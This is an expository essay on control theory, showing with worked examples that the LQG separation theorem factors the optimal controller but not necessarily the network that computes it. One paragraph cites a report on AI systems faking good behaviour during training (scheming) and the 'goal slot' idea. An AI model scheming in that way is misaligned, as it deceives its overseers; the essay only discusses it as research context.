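# Factoring of the optimal solution versus factoring of the network that computes it

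## Estimating, acting, and what it means for the two to be separate

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a furnace, an aircraft or a robot arm, by measuring what it does and acting on the measurements. The device or program that does the steering is the controller. Sensor measurements are usually incomplete and inexact, so Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, has the controller first estimate the system's state from the measurements and then choose the control based on that estimate. For one much-studied class of problems, the best possible controller provably splits into these two steps, a result called the separation theorem.

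Many controllers are now neural networks. Nobody designs their internal layout part by part; training adjusts many numbers until the behaviour is good. The theorem covers the best controller's behaviour and how to calculate it, but not the internal structure of a machine that behaves that way. A network that behaves like the best controller may also have that controller's two halves, with a goal in one of them, but the theorem does not establish this.

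### A heater with a bad thermometer

In a simple example, a small computer resets the power of an electric heater every ten minutes. The temperature of the room is the *state*, the fact about the world that everything else in the problem depends on. The computer can't access the state directly, so it relies on a thermometer on the wall. Each reading is an *observation*, equal to the true temperature plus a random error called measurement noise. Process noise disturbs the room rather than the reading, as when somebody opens a window.

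The homeowner wants the room at 20 degrees. This is the *setpoint*, the value at which the controller is meant to hold the state. The homeowner also wants a modest electricity bill. The *cost* combines both goals in a weighted sum of two terms, the squared gap between temperature and setpoint and the squared departure from the usual heating power. The best controller has the lowest average cost.

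Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and 2 kilowatts of heating keep the room at exactly 20. At that power, nine tenths of any gap from 20 remains after ten minutes. Each extra kilowatt adds half a degree over ten minutes.

The *estimator* keeps a running best guess of the temperature, the state estimate, written x-hat. It predicts what the temperature should be by now, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. How far it moves is the *Kalman gain*, L, and here L is 0.25. The *feedback gain*, K, turns the estimate into an action. Here K is 0.8, so the heater gets an extra 0.8 kilowatts for every degree by which the estimate falls short of the setpoint. In symbols, this is the law that Lee gives for tracking a target:

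power = holding power − K × (x-hat − setpoint)

In one round, the estimate from ten minutes ago was 19 degrees, one degree below the target, so the heater has been running at 2.8 kilowatts. Without the extra 0.8 kilowatts, the gap would have shrunk from 1 degree to 0.9. The extra power should have closed another 0.4, so the prediction is 19.5. The thermometer reads 20.3, which is 0.8 above the prediction. The computer adds a quarter of that difference, 0.2, to get a new estimate of 19.7. The room is apparently still 0.3 degrees short, so the computer sets the power to 2.24 kilowatts.

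Both gains depend on the physics of the room. Beyond that, K depends only on the costs, and L only on the sensor and the noise. As Lee points out, neither gain appears in the equation for the other. In the heater, 0.8 is the best value of K when a squared degree of error costs 1.76 times as much as a squared kilowatt, even if the thermometer gets worse. Similarly, 0.25 is the best value of L when the variance of the disturbances to the room is about 0.13 times the variance of the thermometer's errors, whatever electricity costs. The goal therefore affects only K and the setpoint.

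The heater's computer has to store something from one round to the next, and in the version just described it stores its estimate. A recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its own activity back into itself at the next step, also has a memory. The internal activations it carries from step to step are called its *hidden state*. The name can mislead, because "state" on its own refers here to the room, not the network. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) says that the standard reading of a hidden state is that it tracks a belief about the unobserved state of the world, with estimation and control as separate stages.

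### Three things that can factor

A controller "factors" if it can be divided into an estimator and something that acts on the estimate. This claim can be about any of three objects.

Separation can be a property of the *mapping* alone, meaning the correspondence between what has come in and what goes out. For the heater, the mapping would be an endless table that lists every possible history of readings and power settings, with the next power setting beside each one. The optimal mapping factors if it can be written as an estimator followed by a feedback gain, each computed without the other, which is called *solution factoring* here.

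The claim that estimating and acting are separate can be about an *algorithm*, a procedure for computing the entries of the table. Many algorithms can compute the same table, and only some of them produce an estimate along the way.

Separation can also be a property of the physical network. *Network factoring* means that the network has distinguishable parts, one for estimating and one for acting, and that you can change either without disturbing the other.

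The heater shows how these can come apart. A little algebra removes the estimate from the recipe altogether and leaves a single line:

new power = 0.375 × old power − 0.2 × reading + 5.25

With the old power of 2.8 and the reading of 20.3, the one-line rule gives 2.24, as before. If the two versions start alike, they agree on every sequence of readings, so they compute the same mapping, and that mapping factors. But a box built to run only the one-line rule has no component that holds an estimate of the temperature and none that holds K. It has three knobs, and the table gives the settings they need when something about the problem changes.

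| What changes | Two-step version | One-line version: weight on old power, weight on reading, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K = 0.8, L = 0.25, setpoint 20 | 0.375, 0.2, 5.25 |
| The homeowner cares less about comfort | K falls to 0.4 | 0.525, 0.1, 2.95 |
| The thermometer gets noisier | L falls to 0.1 | 0.45, 0.08, 2.7 |
| The homeowner wants 22 degrees | Setpoint 22, holding power 2.4 | 0.375, 0.2, 5.9 |

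Changing how much comfort matters moves all three knobs, and so does changing the thermometer. The weight on the reading, for example, is K times L, so it depends on both the goal and the noise. If a technician can turn only one knob at a time, the two gains are *entangled*, because no available change alters one without altering the other. A technician who can turn all three at once, and knows by how much, can change one gain and leave the other intact. Whether a thing is entangled therefore depends partly on what changes are available. The setpoint can be changed with a single knob. Raising the constant from 5.25 to 5.9 makes 22 the target and does nothing else, even though the box has no part that anyone would label "setpoint".

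The one-line box stores only the old power, which is the old estimate multiplied by the feedback gain, up to a constant. Leeftink and colleagues describe a recurrent network with the same kind of memory for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and for which the separation theorem holds. The network's hidden state is P times x-hat, rather than x-hat itself, where P is a matrix that depends on the costs. This product is the value gradient, which is how fast the expected future cost changes as the state changes. When a new observation arrives, the network multiplies it by P and L together before adding it to memory. The network is an optimal controller whose mapping factors into estimation and control, but its memory includes the costs from the start.

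*Algorithms* for the same mapping can differ just as much on paper. *Imitation and Transfer Learning for LQG Control* (2023) writes the optimal LQG controller as one fixed matrix that multiplies a record of past inputs and outputs. The paper notes that this form does not reveal any separation, then proves that the same matrix decomposes into an estimation matrix and a control matrix. Both expressions are correct, and a machine could use either to compute the control inputs.

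Some devices have also been described by a two-part algorithm although they plainly have no such parts. James Watt's centrifugal governor regulated steam engines with two metal balls on hinged arms. The engine turned a spindle, which swung the balls outwards, and the rising arms closed the steam valve. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) gave the governor a model of its steam engine, including hidden states and measurement noise, and derived one equation for "perception" and another for "action". Under suitable assumptions, the two equations reduce to the ordinary linearised equation for the engine's speed. Baltieri and colleagues stress that the governor only behaves *as if* it contained this model, which is an observer's description. They add that one might just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. If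 virtually any system can be described this way, as they suspect, then the existence of such a description is weak evidence about what is inside the system.

Engineers can build factoring into a network, and sometimes do. *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the single neural network that people routinely train for nonlinear control and splits it by hand into a recurrent network that estimates a low-dimensional state and a feedforward network that acts on that estimate. The designers justified this split with arguments related to the separation theorem. They probably wouldn't have needed to impose it if training reliably produced it.

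### Two inferences

There are two tempting ways to move between these senses, and both are faulty.

Even when the optimal solution separates into an estimator and a feedback gain, a network that behaves optimally need not contain an estimator and a separate part that holds its goal. The one-line heater is a counterexample, because it behaves optimally and its solution separates, but the box itself isn't divided into those two parts.

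The slide is easy to make because "separation" sounds like a description of machinery. In *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2018) connect the theorem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that perception and action are separate modules of the mind. They argue that the theorem's conditions give this idea formal criteria. One condition is that the estimator must have a copy of the controller's commands. The heater's estimator needs this copy, because without the command for the extra 0.8 kilowatts it would have predicted 19.1 degrees instead of 19.5. Baltieri and Buckley then consider active inference, a theory of the brain that does not use such a copy, and conclude that perception and action are not modular in such a system.

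That argument runs in the opposite direction from the faulty conclusion but makes the same assumption, that the conditions under which a *solution* factors are also the conditions under which an *organism* has modules. An animal could violate every one of those conditions and still have a distinct perceptual module that feeds a distinct motor module, and merely perform worse than the optimum. It could also satisfy all of them and be built like the one-line box. Baltieri and Buckley themselves end by quoting Rudolf Kalman's 1960 remark that one "may separate the problem of physical realization into two stages", and they doubt that it carries over from engineering to natural systems. Kalman meant that a designer is allowed to split the problem this way, which doesn't imply that machines that came about in some other way will be split too.

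Neuroscientists who model movement with optimal control face the same problem. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes the optimal solution as comprising state estimation and a control policy. It says researchers think that different brain regions implement the control of behaviour, but that the usual formulation does not explicitly reflect this assumption. Learning which region does what requires studying the brain itself.

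A network can have visibly separate modules without keeping its model of the world in one and its goal in another, because the division between modules need not match the division between estimating and acting. Suppose the one-line heater is built on two circuit boards. One board multiplies the old power by 0.375, and the other multiplies the reading by −0.2 and adds the constant. A technician can unplug either board, but neither is an estimator, and the numbers on both depend on the goal.

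Trained networks can behave in a similar way. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural modularity, where connections are much denser within groups of neurons than between them, from functional modularity, where the groups do distinct jobs. They trained pairs of 25-neuron modules, gave each module its own image of a handwritten digit, and set a task that (idealising a little) required the modules to share a single bit of information. The modules specialised only weakly in their own digits, even when fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between them existed, and specialised strongly only as the number of connections approached its minimum. These are toy networks that classify digits and have no world model or real goal, so they do not show how often inferring functional modularity from structural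 modularity fails for controllers, but they do show that structure alone cannot support the inference.

This matters for AI safety because some proposals would find the goal inside a trained network and replace it while keeping the network's competence. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith describes the picture behind much of this thinking as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". He considers it a very open question how closely the mechanisms of real networks will match this picture. If they don't match it, a small change to the network may not smoothly redirect it towards a new goal, because the network may have no separate goal component to change.

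## What the separation theorem proves about the best controller

The heater is one case of the LQG problem. In general the state, the observation and the action can each be a list of several numbers, and the task is to find the rule that turns everything observed so far into the next action at the lowest average cost. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, describe the world with two equations:

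x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action and y(t) is the observation. The matrix A describes how the state changes without any action, B describes the effect of an action, and C describes how the observation depends on the state. The process noise w(t) and the measurement noise v(t) are new random draws at every step from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero. W and V are their covariances, which are variances when the noise is a single number.

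Each step costs

x(t)ᵀ Q x(t) + u(t)ᵀ R u(t)

where the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. If the state and the action are single numbers, this is just Q times the squared state plus R times the squared action. Q is the price of being away from the setpoint, which here is zero, and R is the price of effort.

The action at step t may depend on all earlier readings and actions, but not on the reading at t. Zheng and colleagues adopt this delay because it simplifies the formulas, and separation holds with or without it. The heater's computer used its newest reading, as does the controller in Stanford's 2009 lecture slides, *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation*.

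According to the theorem, the best rule is

x-hat(t+1) = A x-hat(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C x-hat(t))

u(t) = −K x-hat(t)

The top line is a Kalman filter, the general form of the heater's estimator. It corrects its prediction by L times the gap between the actual reading and the predicted one. The K in the bottom line is the same K that would be best if the controller could see the state directly. Control theorists call this *certainty equivalence*, because the controller acts on its estimate as if the estimate were certain to be right. Lee warns that certainty equivalence needs its own proof, because minimising estimation error and minimising the cost of control are different problems, and a solution to one need not suit the other.

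Certainty equivalence originated in economics in the 1950s. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, credit Simon and Theil with stating it first. Mitter (1996), in *Filtering and Stochastic Control*, credits Florentin, Joseph and Kushner with later solving special cases of the control problem, and Wonham with the definitive treatment of it.

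### A plant small enough to solve by hand

"Plant" is the engineer's word for the system under control. The plant in this example has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

A, B and C all equal 1, so without any action the state changes only by random drift, and an action of −2 lowers it by 2. The process noise has variance 1 and the sensor noise has variance V = 2. The penalty is the squared state plus R = 6 times the squared action. Because there is only one state, the two gains are numbers, written k and l.

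### Why the problem splits

The proof starts with the estimation error, e = x − x-hat. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the state's equation gives

e(t+1) = (A − L C) e(t) + w(t) − L v(t)

The action u moves the real state by B u, and the estimator adds the same B u to its estimate, so the action does not change the difference between the two.

Suppose the true state of the example plant is 10 and the estimate is 9. The sensor has an error of −0.6, so it reads 9.4, which is 0.4 above the estimate. With l = 1/2, the estimator raises its estimate by 0.2. Process noise adds 0.4 to the state. If the controller applies −3, the state goes to 7.4 and the estimate to 6.2. If it does nothing, they go to 10.4 and 9.2. The estimation error is 1.2 in both cases.

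In discrete time, no rule for choosing actions, even a nonlinear one, can make the readings more informative and so allow a better estimate. The calculation above doesn't show this, because it follows only one estimator's error. It holds because the controller knows its own past actions, so it can subtract their effects from every reading and recover the readings it would have had if it had never acted. The controller therefore has the same information about the noise whichever rule it uses.

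The argument is harder in continuous time because actions and readings influence each other without delay. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, say that a common mistake in the early literature was to assume, without further investigation, that the size of the error does not depend on the control. The assumption is true under suitable conditions, but showing this makes up most of the proof.

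Next comes the cost. The state is x-hat plus e, so its square contains the square of x-hat, the square of e and a cross term. The estimate is the average of the state over everything that the history leaves possible, so the error averages zero whatever the history, and the cross term drops out. The expected cost of a step is then

E[x-hatᵀ Q x-hat + uᵀ R u] + trace(Q S)

E is the expected value, S is the covariance of the estimation error, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Mitter writes the same split for continuous time. Actions affect only the part in x-hat, so the controller cannot reduce the part in S, which is the extra loss from not seeing the state.

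In the example plant, being unable to observe the state directly adds 2 to the average loss per step under either controller. The best controller adds another 3, for a total of 5. A controller with k = 1, designed to cancel the whole estimated state at every step, adds 7, for a total of 9.

The remaining task is to choose actions that minimise the part that depends on x-hat. The controller has the exact value of x-hat, which follows the same kind of equation as the state, driven by actions and unpredictable corrections. The hidden-state problem is therefore now a control problem with a visible state, x-hat.

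Such problems can be solved backwards from the future. For the example plant, suppose that the expected future cost of being at x-hat is P times x-hat squared, plus a constant. An action u costs R u² now and leads to a future cost of P (x-hat + u)², plus a constant for the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −P/(P + R) × x-hat

so k = P/(P + R). The noise adds to the bill but not to the derivative, which is why the best action is the one that would be best without noise. Stanford carries out the same backward calculation with matrices. Lee reaches the result by another route, rewriting the whole cost as a constant plus a squared term that is zero exactly when u = −K x-hat, which also shows that no other choice of actions does as well.

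### Two equations with one ingredient in common

The number P has to be consistent with itself, because the cost of being somewhere now includes the cost of where one will be next. For matrices, this requirement is the control Riccati equation:

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB (BᵀPB + R)⁻¹ BᵀPA + Q

K = (BᵀPB + R)⁻¹ BᵀPA

The error covariance S has to satisfy a similar requirement. Each reading removes some uncertainty, each step of process noise puts some back, and in the long run the two balance. This is the estimation Riccati equation:

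S = A S Aᵀ − A S Cᵀ (C S Cᵀ + V)⁻¹ C S Aᵀ + W

L = A S Cᵀ (C S Cᵀ + V)⁻¹

(Zheng and colleagues use the letters P and S the other way round.)

The control equation contains the dynamics (A and B) and the costs (Q and R). The estimation equation contains the dynamics (A), the sensor (C) and the noise (W and V). Two teams can therefore solve the equations independently, as long as both know A.

Both gains depend on the plant's dynamics, A. If only nine tenths of the example plant's state carried over from one step to the next, so that A was 0.9, the best k would fall from about 0.33 to 0.26 and the best l from 0.5 to 0.42. K therefore combines the goal, as expressed in the costs, with knowledge of how the world responds. Lee shows in an exercise that multiplying all the costs by the same number leaves K unchanged, so K reflects only how much errors matter relative to effort, not how much either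 matters in absolute terms.

For the example plant, both Riccati equations shrink to school algebra. The control equation becomes P² = P + R. With R = 6 the positive solution is P = 3, since 9 = 3 + 6, and

k = P/(P + R) = 3/9 = 1/3

The estimation equation becomes S² = S + V. With V = 2 the positive solution is S = 2, since 4 = 2 + 2, and

l = S/(S + V) = 2/4 = 1/2

At each step, the best controller cancels a third of the estimated state and corrects its estimate by half the surprise, which is the reading minus the estimate. If the estimate is 6, the action is −2. If the reading for that step is 8, the surprise is 2 and the correction is 1, so the next estimate is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 and the next action is −5/3.

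If the penalty on effort doubles to R = 12, the control equation gives P = 4, since 16 = 4 + 12, and k falls to 4/16 = 1/4. R does not appear in the estimation equation, so l is still 1/2. From the same estimate of 6, the controller now applies a smaller action, −1.5. It corrects the estimate from the sensor as before, so a reading of 8 still adds 1, and the next estimate is 6 − 1.5 + 1 = 5.5.

### What the theorem needs

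Linearity is the most important condition. The action vanished from the error equation because it shifts the state and the estimate by equal amounts, which it generally would not do if the dynamics were nonlinear. The sensor must be linear too, and its noise must not depend on what the controller does. The quadratic cost makes the best action depend on the average of the possible states and not on how widely they are spread. The controller must also have access to the matrices and a record of its past observations and actions, and there must be no limit on the size of its actions. When conditions like these fail, an action can be worth taking for the information it provides, and estimation and control may no longer separate.

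Zheng and colleagues add some technical conditions for constant gains like those in the example. Roughly, actions and process noise must each be able to affect every part of the state, and every part must eventually affect both the readings and the cost.

Separation does not require Gaussian noise. Georgiou and Lindquist prove it for linear systems with a wide class of other noises, including noise that arrives in sudden jumps. The gain K stays the same. The state estimate is still the average of the possible states given the history, but a Kalman filter may no longer be able to compute it.

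The optimal solution can factor even when the estimation error depends on the actions. Control theorists say that a problem has no *dual effect* when actions do not influence how uncertain the controller will be. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a setting where this condition fails. The certainty-equivalent action can still be optimal in that setting, provided that the expected future cost is insensitive to the information the action generates. Factoring therefore does not prove that actions bring no information.

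Engineers also use the word "separation" for a weaker fact about stability. Without noise, the estimation error in the example is multiplied by 1 − l at each step, and once the error is negligible, the state is multiplied by 1 − k. So any k and l between 0 and 2 will bring the plant to rest, even if they suit the costs and the noise badly. Lee distinguishes this fact from the theorem because a stable controller may be far from the best one.

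### What exactly was proved

The theorem is about control laws, which Van de Water and Willems define as maps from observations to actions that do not look into the future. Earlier writers had defined certainty equivalence as replacing every random quantity by its mean, but the result depends on how the problem is written. Suppose a random multiplier in the dynamics is 1 or 9 with equal chance. One engineer replaces it with its mean, 5. Another works with its square root, which is 1 or 3, and replaces that with its mean, 2, so the multiplier becomes 2² = 4. The two engineers now choose different actions for the same system. Defining certainty equivalence through the map from observations to actions removes this ambiguity.

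For the example plant it is possible to write out the whole map. If the controller starts with an estimate of zero, each action is a weighted sum of past readings:

u(t) = −1/6 y(t−1) − 1/36 y(t−2) − 1/216 y(t−3) − …

Each weight is a sixth of the one before. In general, the newest reading gets the weight −k × l, and each step further back multiplies the weight by 1 − k − l. The table gives the weights for four versions of the problem.

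| Effort cost R | Sensor noise V | k | l | Weights on the last three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6, −1/36, −1/216 |
| 12 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8, −1/32, −1/128 |
| 6 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/9, −1/27, −1/81 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6, −1/36, −1/216 |

As with the knobs of the one-line heater, changing either the price of effort or the sensor changes every weight.

The controller for heavily penalised effort and a good sensor (R = 6, V = 2) also has exactly the same weights as the controller for lightly penalised effort and a poor sensor (R = 2, V = 6). Swapping k and l changes neither their product nor their sum, so it doesn't change the map. One design limits effort and the other discounts a noisy sensor, but the two controllers behave identically. The theorem determines the best map from the penalties and the noise, but an engineer who knows only the map and the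 plant cannot tell which of the two goals the controller serves. If the engineer also knows the noise, they can work out the relative penalty on effort.

Zheng and colleagues note that the optimal controller is unique only in the frequency domain, which describes a controller purely by how its outputs respond to its inputs. Any similarity transformation, meaning an invertible change of the controller's internal variables with the gains adjusted to match, gives another controller with the same behaviour and the same minimal cost. For example, a controller that stored twice the estimate and multiplied it by half of K would be just as good.

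The estimate in the theorem, x-hat, is a mathematical quantity: the average state given a history of readings and actions. Anyone with that history can calculate it, whatever produced the actions. The proof uses x-hat to find the best action and to show that no other rule does better. It does not refer to any device, so it gives no reason to favour one device over another that acts in the same way.

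## How one best controller can be computed by many different networks

A small recurrent network can carry out the best LQG rule exactly. The estimator's equation contains the action u(t), but the best action is always −K x-hat(t). Substituting this, and writing h for the hidden state, which for now is simply x-hat, gives

h(t+1) = (A − BK − LC) h(t) + L y(t)

u(t) = −K h(t)

At each step, the network multiplies its hidden state by the recurrent matrix A − BK − LC and adds the new reading multiplied by the input matrix L. The output matrix −K turns the hidden state into an action. For the example plant with R = 6 and V = 2, where k = 1/3 and l = 1/2, the recurrent, input and output matrices are the numbers 1/6, 1/2 and −1/3. When the hidden state is 6, the network applies the action −2. A new reading of 8 then changes the hidden state to 6/6 + 8/2 = 5, the same estimate as before.

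K appears in both the output matrix, where it sets the action, and the recurrent matrix, where it accounts for the action's effect on the plant, just as the heater's estimator accounted for the extra power. Without K in the recurrent matrix, the recurrent weight would be 1/2, and the network would update its estimate as if it had not acted.

A designer could instead feed the action back to the estimator as a separate input. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, describes an observer (the general term for such an estimator) as a system that takes in both the inputs and the outputs of the plant. The recurrent matrix is then A − LC, and K appears only in the output matrix. So even when the hidden state is exactly the state estimate, the goal can affect one matrix or two, depending on how the network is wired.

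### Changing what the hidden units store

A similarity transformation makes the hidden state T times x-hat, where T is any invertible matrix, and changes the weights to match.

| | Hidden state is x-hat | Hidden state is T x-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent matrix | A − BK − LC | T (A − BK − LC) T⁻¹ |
| Input matrix | L | T L |
| Output matrix | −K | −K T⁻¹ |

Control theorists call each version, with its own internal variables and weights, a *realization* of the same controller. The input matrix multiplies each reading once, the recurrent matrix multiplies it once for every step it spends in memory, and the output matrix multiplies it at the end. Each T in this product is next to a T⁻¹, so the two cancel and the network's behaviour stays the same.

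With one hidden unit, T can only rescale the unit or flip its sign, but with more units it can also mix them. Suppose a cart on a track has two state variables, position and velocity, and the best action is −(2 × position + 4 × velocity). One network has one unit for its estimate of position and another for its estimate of velocity. If the estimates are 3 and 1, the action is −10. Another network has one unit for the sum of the two estimates and one for their difference, so its units hold 4 and 2. Its output weights are −3 and 1, so it produces the same action, −3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = −10. Neither unit in the second network represents position or velocity alone, but anyone who knows T can recover both. Position is half the sum of the two units' values, and velocity is half their difference.

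In each of these networks, some linear formula therefore extracts the estimate from the hidden state. But the estimate may be spread over all the units, and the formula differs between networks.

### What training on the cost can settle

Training might still tend to produce the version in which each unit holds one part of the estimate. One can check this by treating every entry of the three matrices as an adjustable weight and studying how the long-run cost depends on these weights. Zheng and colleagues did this for networks with n hidden variables, where n is the number of state variables in the plant.

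Gradient descent stops at a *stationary point*, a setting of the weights at which no small change alters the cost to first order. Zheng and colleagues call a controller *minimal* if its readings can influence every part of its hidden state and every part of the hidden state eventually affects its actions. They proved that all minimal stationary points are globally optimal, and that any two of them differ only by a similarity transformation. Their proof sets the gradient to zero and solves for the three matrices. The solution gives the gains K and L from the two Riccati equations but always leaves T undetermined.

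T has n² entries, and for a minimal controller each choice of T gives a different set of weights. The optimal networks therefore form a surface with n² dimensions. For a plant with ten state variables, one sensor and one action, the network has 100 recurrent weights, 10 input weights and 10 output weights. An engineer could change these 120 weights in 100 independent directions without changing the network's behaviour.

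For the example plant, the surface is a curve. The recurrent weight must be 1/6, and the input and output weights must multiply to −1/6. The pairs 1/2 and −1/3, 1 and −1/6, and −1/2 and 1/3 are all on the curve. The curve has two branches because both weights can change sign together but neither can be zero. If either were zero, the readings would have no effect on the actions and the plant would drift away. Gradient descent cannot safely cross from one branch to the other, but it doesn't need to, because the networks on both branches compute the same best controller. Zheng and colleagues show that the set of stabilizing controllers never has more than two separate pieces, and that when there are two, a similarity transformation turns one into the other.

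The cost is the same everywhere on the surface, so policy-gradient training, which adjusts a controller's weights to lower its cost, does not steer them towards the readable network, in which T is the identity matrix. The starting weights and step size determine where on the surface training stops.

The choice of T can also affect the course of training. Zheng and colleagues give a formula for how the gradient changes under T, which implies that two networks with identical behaviour can behave differently after a gradient update. Kraisler and Mesbahi (2024), in *Output-feedback Synthesis Orbit Geometry*, removed this dependence by designing a gradient descent for a space in which all networks that differ only by T count as one point. In their numerical tests, it was much faster and more robust than ordinary gradient descent. That is a good reason to ignore T during training, but doing so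 does not help make the trained network's hidden units readable.

The problem also arises with costs that aren't quadratic. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) points out that similarity transformations also leave the cost unchanged in H-infinity control, which guards against the worst disturbance rather than the average one. Any training objective that depends only on how the controller behaves must have the same value for all networks that produce the same behavior.

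An objective that also depends on the weights, such as one with weight decay (a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights), can break the tie. On the curve for the example plant, a very light penalty favours an input weight and an output weight of equal size, about 0.41 and −0.41. The hidden unit then holds about 0.82 times the estimate, which is no more natural than any other multiple. In larger networks, weight decay does not single out one network, because rotating the hidden state leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so a network for the cart could still mix position with velocity.

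The cost can favor one of these equivalent networks if it depends on the start of a run. The LQG cost doesn't, because it is a long-run average. In *On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control*, Duan, Cao and colleagues (2022) studied plants without noise whose cost accumulates from the first step. In their main case, the hidden state starts at a random value that is correlated with the plant's initial state. Changing T without changing this starting value changes what the value represents, and so changes the first few actions. They found that there is then at most one stationary point at which every part of the hidden state affects the actions, and that the initial correlations determine its T.

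In the one-variable examples, the hidden state and the plant's state both start with an average square of 1, and their average product is 0.25. The best linear guess of the initial state is therefore a quarter of the initial hidden value, so at such a stationary point the hidden unit must hold four times the estimate. The cost does select one network here, but the scale of that network's hidden state depends on the starting values. If the hidden state always starts at zero, as it often does in practice, T has no effect even on the first few actions, because T times zero is zero.

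### Optimal networks with idle parts

The result of Zheng and colleagues does not cover stationary points that are not minimal, and the controllers at these points can be bad. Suppose the plant settles down by itself and a network has input and output weights of zero, so that it never acts. Changing only the input weights has no effect because the output weights are still zero, and changing only the output weights has no effect because the hidden state carries no signal. The gradient is therefore zero even though the network is useless. *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient methods can get stuck near some of these points, and proposes random changes to the idle part of the controller that let training escape.

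There are also optimal controllers with idle parts. Zheng and colleagues take from earlier work a continuous-time plant with two state variables for which the best action is −2 times the estimate of the first variable. The estimate of the second variable turns out to have no effect on any action, now or later. A network with a single hidden unit can therefore control the plant optimally, using

rate of change of h = −3h + y

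u = −2h

This network contains no estimate of the second variable, although the theorem's x-hat includes one, so optimal behaviour does not require a full state estimate. In a two-unit version, the spare unit can hold almost anything that dies away, so the optimal networks for this plant can differ by more than T. Such plants are probably rare. Zheng, Sun and co-workers conjecture that a randomly chosen LQG problem has a minimal optimal controller with probability one.

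### How the goal and the noise can trade places

The best controller for R = 6 and V = 2 (expensive effort and a good sensor) behaves exactly like the one for R = 2 and V = 6 (cheap effort and a bad sensor), in which k and l have traded places. Even someone who knows all the network's weights and the plant's dynamics cannot tell which of the two it is. The recurrent weight is

1 − k − l = 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

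and the product of its input and output weights is

−k × l = −1/3 × 1/2 = −1/6

Neither number changes when k and l swap.

The individual input and output weights do not help either, because the scale of the hidden unit is unknown. For example, the network with weights 1/6, 1/2 and −1/3 fits both sensors. With the good sensor, the hidden unit holds the estimate itself. With the bad sensor, it holds 1.5 times the estimate, so the input weight is 1.5 × 1/3 = 1/2 and the output weight is (−1/2) / 1.5 = −1/3. A hidden value of 6 therefore corresponds to an estimate of 6 with the good sensor and 4 with the bad one. The action is −2 in both cases, because the controller cancels a third of the estimate with the good sensor and half of it with the bad one.

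A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by knowing the sensor noise or by measuring the plant's true state. When the hidden value is 6, the true state averages 6 with the good sensor and 4 with the bad one. Either way, the missing information comes from the environment in which the network was optimal, not from the network.

Feeding the action back on a separate wire doesn't reveal the scale of the hidden unit, because the signal on the wire is always a fixed multiple of the hidden state. Training can therefore settle on any pair of recurrent and wire weights that has the same combined effect. In the standard design for the good sensor, the recurrent weight is 1/2 and the wire weight is 1, which gives 1/2 − 1 × 1/3 = 1/6. A recurrent weight of 2/3 and a wire weight of 3/2 give exactly the same behaviour, since 2/3 − 3/2 × 1/3 is also 1/6. This second pair looks like the standard design for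 the bad sensor, so someone who assumed the standard design would infer the wrong goal.

Larger plants have more of these alternatives. An engineer can design a controller by choosing how fast the state should settle under feedback and how fast the estimation error should shrink. In the example, these rates are factors of 1 − k = 2/3 and 1 − l = 1/2 per step. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) works through a plant with two state variables, in which the designer chooses two rates for feedback and two for the estimator, then solves a single equation for the controller. The equation depends on the four rates but not on which two belong to feedback. If all four are different real numbers, there are six ways to assign two of them to feedback, and each gives a different K and L for the same controller. Some assignments may not be optimal for any costs and noise, so knowing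 that the controller is optimal may rule some out.

### A hidden unit that stores the value gradient

The value-gradient network that Leeftink and colleagues describe, whose hidden state is P times x-hat, is just the similarity transformation with T = P, as long as P is invertible. (They put a factor of one half in front of the quadratic costs, which removes a 2 from the derivative.)

They work in continuous time, but the same change of variables applies to the example plant. With R = 6, P is 3, so the network's recurrent, input and output weights are 1/6, 3/2 and −1/9. An estimate of 6 becomes a hidden value of 18, and the action is −18/9 = −2. If the reading is 8, the next hidden value is 18/6 + 3/2 × 8 = 15, which is three times the ordinary network's estimate of 5.

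If effort is penalized more heavily and R rises to 12, P rises to 4 and the weights become 1/4, 2 and −1/16. Even the input weight has changed, although the sensor and the noise are the same. In the version that stores the estimate, the input weight would stay at 1/2.

The table compares four networks for the same plant. Each cell gives the recurrent, input and output weights in that order.

| What the hidden unit holds | R = 6, V = 2 | Effort costs more: R = 12, V = 2 | Sensor is noisier: R = 6, V = 6 |
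|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | 1/6, 1/2, −1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, −1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 |
| The value gradient, P times the estimate | 1/6, 3/2, −1/9 | 1/4, 2, −1/16 | 1/3, 1, −1/9 |
| The action | 1/6, −1/6, 1 | 1/4, −1/8, 1 | 1/3, −1/9, 1 |
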